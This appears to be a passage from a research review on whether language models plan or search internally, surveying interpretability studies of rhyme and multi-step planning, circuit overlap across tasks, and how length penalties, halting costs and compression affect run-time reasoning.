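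Haiku's planning has some features of search. It represents at least two candidate words before it writes the line, and the one it favours affects the words leading up to it. The insertions also show that it can write towards different target words, which is a narrow form of the retargetability in Wentworth's definition. But nobody has shown that Haiku predicts how each possible line would turn out and compares the results. It may favour "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. Two candidates would also count for little under Vendrov's definition.

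The plan is also short-lived. Its goal is the last word of the current line, and the next line needs a new goal. A model could plan every rhyme this way without having the kind of lasting objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

### How common this planning is

Smaller models often succeed without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, so it had improvised the rhyme. They also tested 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. By their criteria, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither category clearly.

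In one of the 13, the model had to sort pairs by their second item. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was preparing to specify that item as "1", since Python counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

Gemma's base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes had competing plans. For one formula, it prepared to write both a "2" and a minus sign, then followed the wrong plan. It produced the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the instruction training had improved the model's choice of plans but had not created its ability to plan.

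In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter definition of planning. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation caused it both to produce a particular later word and to write a suitable lead-up to that word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant".

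Only the largest model reliably chose "an". It had features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and suppressing them made its choices worse. Some smaller models had such features too, but theirs were too weak. When the researchers made them five times as active, these models became much more likely to choose "an". The researchers found similar features when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before saying how many dogs were left. A stored phrase is a less plausible explanation there than it is for "an accountant".

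The same models planned little when they wrote couplets, and retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme, the larger models ended on a different sound about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling this kind of planning universal after testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added it to the model's values at the end of a new first line. The second line usually ended with the new rhyme, and its earlier words often changed too. In one Gemma model, "true joy will sing" became "bathed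 in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then asking each model to complete what remained. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. This may be a more sensitive test than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the models could not use the first line to choose a rhyme.

Part of the disagreement is about where the plan is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. With probes, they found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of cases, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models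 still relied on the last word of the first line, even though probes could detect the rhyme at the line break.

Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme in every model by altering the last word's values, but altering the values at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Altering the last word's values is much like giving the model a different first line, so a new rhyme doesn't show that the model had already chosen a word. Changes in the words leading up to the rhyme are better evidence, but a model could favour phrases that tend to end in a certain sound without choosing a specific word. Most open models seem to track the rhyme from early on, and fewer seem to choose the word in advance as Haiku did.

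Planning increased with model size in all three of the 2026 studies, whereas Shah expected a larger network to replace tree search with heuristics. But rhyme planning is much weaker than tree search, and the models studied are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their errors. Standard training also puts little pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct earlier words. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan.

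None of these studies followed a model's planning throughout its training, so they cannot show whether the models that improvise had planned earlier.

### How far ahead a single pass can look

Rhymes require little foresight, so *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that needs more. The task is like a maze in which several corridors of equal length lead out from a central room. The model receives a jumbled list of the connections between rooms and has to name the first room on the way to a given exit, without writing out any reasoning. Nothing near the centre shows which corridor is right.

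The researchers trained each model on corridors of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to plan up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan five. GPT-5.4, which they could not fine-tune, planned seven after seeing examples in its prompt. Training on six steps or more failed completely. But after training on shorter corridors, GPT-4o did better than chance at up to eight steps, so it could carry out longer plans than it could learn directly.

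A theoretical result also suggests that the number of layers is not the main obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with $k$ layers that can look

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead in a search. With eight layers, that is 33 steps. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained also had eight layers, but it learned only three. The two results concern different setups, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the gap fits the earlier point that gradient descent has trouble finding a procedure that is useless until all its parts work. The theoretical network can learn its search from carefully chosen examples of written reasoning, which reward each step.

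The corridor task doesn't require much search either. A model that starts at the exit and works backwards has only one room to go to at each step, so it never has to compare routes. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it learned to do this.

### Shared machinery or separate circuits

If language models had general-purpose machinery for reasoning, different tasks should use many of the same components. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested this with 46 tasks and six models of 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers compared pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each neuron the score

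$$(z-z')\,g,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are its activity on the two problems and $g$ measures how sensitive the model's answer is to that activity.

The top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Arithmetic, logic and computer code shared many neurons, so the models have some machinery that serves several kinds of formal reasoning, but they do not seem to use the same neurons for every kind of reasoning.

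Han and colleagues suggest that this division into separate groups of neurons stops different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other. It does not result from pressure to save computation, since training did not penalize active neurons in these models. If they are right, specialized circuits in a trained network are not evidence that efficiency pressure has broken up a general one.

Language models also use partly different components for different tasks within a domain. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operator were unique to it. In Gemma-9B, checking sums and solving word problems depend on largely different attention heads, according to *K-MSHC* (2025). The same is true of planning. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhyme information in one Gemma model contribute little when the model plans the answer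 to a question, and Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in the models they studied as piecemeal. These results resemble the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go.

How much of a model two tasks appear to share depends on the size of the parts researchers compare. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap substantially. In Gemma-2 models, any two tasks shared 62% to 100% of their components, as measured by one method. When the circuits consisted of single neurons, the overlap was at most 19%, except between two closely related tests. A model may therefore use the same layers for different tasks but apply different rules within them.

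Low overlap can also be misleading. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even variants of a single task shared on average only 30% to 66% of their most important connections. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found little overlap between grammar tasks and tasks that use language to reason or recall facts, but the grammar tasks overlapped no more with one another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found a clearer separation between language and arithmetic.

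The scoring method gives zero to any neuron that behaves identically on both problems in a pair ($z=z'$), however much it contributes to the model's output. The method could therefore miss the neurons that control a general search procedure, if that procedure runs the same way on both problems. The evidence so far favours many partly separate circuits, but it does not rule out a small controller that they share.

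### Searching in writing

As Millidge suggested, a language model could also search across many forward passes. In a maze, it could write down each corridor it tries and each dead end it reaches. Each pass would need only a simple rule for choosing the next corridor from this record, but together the passes would explore and compare routes. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can carry out several search algorithms in this way. Given a record of the steps so far, the transformer assigns each possible next step exactly the probability that the algorithm would.

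Writing out the path made a large difference in the corridor task. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write it from the exit back to the centre solved problems 20 steps deep, the longest the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

Models may do a looser kind of search even when they are not reasoning explicitly. A person listing animals might name pets until they run out, then move on to farm animals. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity differs between when they stay within a group of related concepts and when they look for a new group.

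Even if researchers find only heuristics within a forward pass, the model may therefore still search in its written reasoning. People can inspect written search more easily than search inside a pass, and Xu and colleagues argue that models may have to write out any plan too deep for a single pass. But a penalty on the length of the reasoning applies directly to written search.

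## What happens when models are trained to compute less

Written reasoning is the easiest run-time work to remove from a language model, because developers can delete the steps from the training examples and train the model to answer without them. Other experiments allow extra computation but penalize the model for using it, or shrink the network. None of the experiments started with a model known to contain an internal optimizer, and few of their tasks require comparing options. They test the broader claim that pressure to compute less replaces run-time work with something quicker, and they show where the replacement fails.

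### Removing written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, to multiply large numbers by writing out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. They then deleted the steps from the training examples, eight tokens at a time, starting from the front. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the tokens of the written steps and $y$ the answer, the loss after deleting $s$ tokens is

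$$-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x).$$

By the time $s$ reaches $m$, the model has to go straight from the question to the answer.

The researchers also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The last three columns give accuracy on new problems.

| Task and model | Length of written steps (tokens) | Trained only on answers | Trained to write steps | After gradual removal |
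|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 246 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Word problems, GPT-2 Small | 24 | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Word problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 24 | 28% | 74% | 31% |
| Word problems, Mistral 7B | 24 | 38% | 68% | 51% |

On nine-digit multiplication, the final model was 11 times faster than the one that wrote out its steps. It cannot have memorized the answers, because there are about $8\times10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers and training included 808,000. It must therefore still carry out some procedure, which training compressed and moved from written steps into the forward passes.

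The word problems needed only a tenth as much writing as multiplication, yet every model lost accuracy when it stopped writing out the steps. This is probably because multiplication always takes the same steps, while each word problem needs different ones. Logan's experiments with people also found that practice makes a task automatic only when the practice is consistent.

On the harder task of multiplying 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could drop some but not all of its steps. It then got more than 70% of answers right at four times the original speed. Deng and colleagues tested each model only on numbers with as many digits as those in its training, so a procedure that works for nine digits might fail for eight.

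Whether the network learned the compiled solution depended as much on how it was trained as on its capacity. The same network could solve nine-digit multiplication in its forward passes, but ordinary training on questions and answers never produced that solution. On seven-digit problems, training also failed when the researchers removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight. Under one fast schedule, two runs differed only in their random starting point, and only one produced a model that could multiply. The network had to learn the slow written procedure first, although supervised training can often fit rules directly to the right answers.

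Later methods replace the written steps with internal vectors. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each of these hidden steps separately, which makes training more stable.

Long multiplication involves no choice between options. Deng and colleagues describe a system called Searchformer that comes closer to search. Its developers first trained a transformer to write out the steps of A*, the route-finding algorithm, and then trained it further on the shorter records it sometimes produced. After this training, the model still searched, but in fewer steps than its original examples used.

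### Tasks that could and could not be compiled

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the intermediate text all at once in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title uses psychologists' terms for quick, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The researchers first had Meta's language model Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using methods that write intermediate text. They kept the answers that stayed the same across repeated attempts or small changes to the question, then trained the same model to give those answers directly. They compare this to a driver's route to work becoming automatic.

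| Task | Direct answers before | With intermediate text | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Factual questions with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Judging replies from a different benchmark | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
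| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

For the two judging tasks, the figures are rates of agreement with human judges. The original method listed criteria, scored the replies on each one and combined the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens, while the trained model used four. The trained model also did well on replies from a benchmark not covered in its training, so it had learned more than the answers to particular examples. But it agreed with people less often than GPT-4 did on reasoning, coding and extracting information.

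The rise in accuracy from 30% to 98% on the last-letter task overstates how much the method compiled. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and accuracy rose to 69.5%. More than half the gain may therefore have come from practice at the task. The coin problem is better evidence because the control did not improve accuracy there.

The clearest failure was on maths problems, where the model did no better after training than it had before without written steps. This was partly because only 57% of its training answers were correct. It also had just 7,461 examples, while Deng and colleagues used 378,000. Using more data and removing the written steps gradually can evidently work much better, since Mistral scored 51% that way, but even Mistral did better when it wrote out its steps.

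Both teams deleted the written reasoning steps instead of penalizing the model for using them. Their results show what a network can learn to do without them, but not whether a penalty would lead gradient descent to the same solution.

### Rewarding shorter answers

A length penalty leaves the choice to training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, applied this to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a token budget. One version of the model, L1-Max, earned nothing for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it earned

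$$r=\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(b-\ell)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big),$$

where $b$ is the budget, $\ell$ the length of the answer, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.0003, the value the researchers used in an earlier stage of training. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns

$$0.0003\times(2{,}000-1{,}000)+0.5=0.8,$$

and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.5. On an easy problem, the short answer might be right 95% of the time and the long one 99%. The average rewards are then 0.76 and about 0.50, so training favours the short answer. On a hard problem, with success rates of 20% and 50%, the averages are 0.16 and 0.25, and training favours the long one. The longer answer pays whenever it makes success more than 1.6 times as likely. As in the earlier calculation about rare cases, a charge on computation can leave the slow method in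 place where the quick one often fails.

The training algorithm strengthens this effect because it scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts are correct, their scores differ only because of length, and training rewards the shortest. If all the attempts are wrong, they all earn zero, and the length penalty has no effect.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1-Max with a model that had the same starting point and the same limit of 4,000 tokens during training, but no length penalty. Its results on each kind of problem were as follows:

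- **Familiar problems.** L1-Max matched the other model's average accuracy on maths tests. It sometimes used half as many tokens as L1-Exact, a version that had to hit a target length whatever the problem.
- **Hard problems.** L1-Exact scored about one percentage point lower than the unpenalized model, and most of the loss came from AIME, a difficult maths competition. L1-Max avoided the loss by adjusting its length to the difficulty of the problem.
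- **Unfamiliar problems.** On tests of graduate-level science and law-school admission, which the penalty training did not include, accuracy still rose steadily with the budget. Extra length helped less on a test of general knowledge.

Both models had a limit of 4,000 tokens, so comparing them does not measure what they lost relative to their ancestor, which could write up to 24,000.

L1 also became better at reasoning briefly. With about 720 tokens per problem, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths tests, while the ordinary model it was derived from averaged 41.0% with slightly more tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that training carried patterns from long reasoning into short reasoning. That would be partial amortization, though L1 had also practised maths much more. Longer reasoning was still useful, and its content was different. Words associated with checking and self-correction were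 about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. Most words that suggest exploration were rarer in the longer answers, but "alternatively" was more common. Word counts are a crude measure, but they give no sign that the model had stopped considering other approaches.

The form of the penalty matters a lot on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested several. A penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because it discouraged the longer reasoning those problems need. Dividing a set total penalty evenly among the steps avoided this drop and gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which penalizes some steps more than others, reached the same accuracy with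 3,486 tokens.

*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simple length penalties often reduce performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. Many developers now relax the penalty on hard problems. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on a correct answer is proportional to

$$s^{\gamma},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that solve the problem. With $\gamma=1$, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time carries nine times the penalty of one that it solves 10% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several similar schemes. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) treats easy and hard problems separately during training. On easy problems, its model wrote much less without losing accuracy. On hard ones, it wrote more than before and became more accurate.

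Models trained this way reason at length on hard problems partly because their developers designed the training to have that effect. L1-Max is better evidence that efficiency pressure can preserve long reasoning, because its reward formula didn't depend on problem difficulty.

A model can shorten its reasoning without searching less, because models often keep writing after they have found the answer. One method in the *Reward Modeling* review identifies the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer and penalizes only the text after it. A model could drop that text and still explore as many possibilities as before.

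### Charging for each step inside the network

Some networks can choose how long to compute before they produce any output, like the transformer that Moosa and colleagues trained with a penalty on repeated layers. Alex Graves introduced an influential early version, in which a small halting unit decides when to stop, in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). With no limit, Graves notes, such a network tends to continue for as long as it can, because extra time helps it avoid errors. The training loss therefore includes a charge:

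$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\mathcal{L}+\tau\sum_t\big(N(t)+R(t)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures errors, $N(t)$ is the number of steps the network takes on input $t$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily computation time is penalized. $R(t)$ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the halting unit's output. Gradient descent needs this smooth term because $N(t)$ is a whole number and changes only in jumps.

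This method was unstable and very sensitive to the choice of $\tau$. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treated halting as a matter of probability instead. At step $n$, their network halts with probability $\lambda_n$ if it has not halted already, so the overall probability of stopping at that step is

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

If the first three values of $\lambda$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the network stops at the third step with probability $0.9\times0.8\times0.8\approx0.58$. PonderNet's penalty grows as the halting probabilities depart from a pattern the researchers choose in advance, such as one that averages ten steps. It does not add a penalty for each step.

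PonderNet was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity has few shortcuts, because changing any element from 1 to −1 changes the answer. On familiar inputs, PonderNet was more accurate than Graves's method and used fewer steps. When the preset pattern averaged ten steps, the network learned to use about three, even though the penalty favoured more computation.

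To see how the methods handled unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained networks on lists with up to 48 non-zero elements and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and took about five steps, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. This is the clearest case of a network that learned to compute less but could still compute more for harder problems. The increase from three steps to five is less clear, because the two figures come from separate experiments with different list sizes.

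PonderNet failed on parity only when the preset pattern allowed about one step on average. Under that much pressure, the network did not learn a quicker rule that gave the same answers.

Learned halting doesn't always adapt so well. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared halting methods on binary addition, using transformers that repeat their layers. Networks trained with PonderNet's method often settled on a nearly fixed number of steps, and their results depended on the order of the training data. The paper's own method used reinforcement learning to decide when to stop, with a moderate reward for keeping the stopping point random. It gave the highest accuracy on problems outside the training range, and its results varied least between runs. A network that always stops at the same step cannot spend extra computation on hard cases,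 so whether a network keeps that ability depends on the details of training as well as on the penalty for computation time.

Parity and addition require several steps of computation but no comparison of plans. Among the networks known to plan, the one trained on Sokoban comes closest to learned halting. It had to make extra moves to get extra computation, yet it still walked in circles when it needed more time.

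### What compression removes

Pruning and quantization reduce what a network can store or compute, without separately penalizing computation time. Earlier work had shown that developers could prune or quantize image classifiers heavily with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues examined the damage by looking for the individual images on which pruned and unpruned classifiers disagreed most.

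These images were harder than average for other networks and for people. Compression reduced accuracy most on unusual examples, which were rare in the training data. Pruned networks were also less accurate on corrupted images and on natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. Heavy pruning caused much more uneven harm than the forms of quantization the researchers tried.

A developer who checks only the smaller network's overall accuracy could easily miss such a loss. If unusual cases make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

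Reasoning models seem to lose more than rare facts when pruned. In the 2026 tests described earlier, pruning hurt language models' reasoning far more than their knowledge, and it left small Sudoku-solving networks unable to finish a puzzle. This is probably because one damaged step can spoil the result of a procedure with many steps, while a damaged rule affects only the cases it covers.

### Cheaper models with unknown mechanisms

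Commercial models have also become cheaper for a given level of performance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The index combines benchmarks of scientific reasoning, factual knowledge and practical work, so the saving applies to general performance and not to one narrow skill.

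Most of the difference could simply be price. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, so it would cost 20% as much even if it used exactly as many tokens. For cached input, which is text that the model has already processed, Sol's price is only a tenth of Astra's. If half of Astra's bill were for cached input and the rest for other tokens, the same token use would cost

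$$0.5\times10\%+0.5\times20\%=15\%$$

as much with Sol. The reported saving is thus compatible with no reduction in tokens at all.

Cost and token use can move in opposite directions. In late September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, although the newer model wrote 10% to 30% more output tokens. Prices also don't measure how much computation each token takes, since they depend on hardware and the profit the company wants as well.

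OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. That would mean less written reasoning, which could have several causes. The models might have better rules, waste less text after finding an answer, choose more promising approaches first, or compare more options inside each forward pass. Benchmark scores and bills cannot distinguish between these explanations.

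The overall score also hides at least one decline. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the main index but three points lower on a separate index of coding ability. Artificial Analysis traced the loss to a 14-point drop on one test, in which the new model was more likely to omit key facts.
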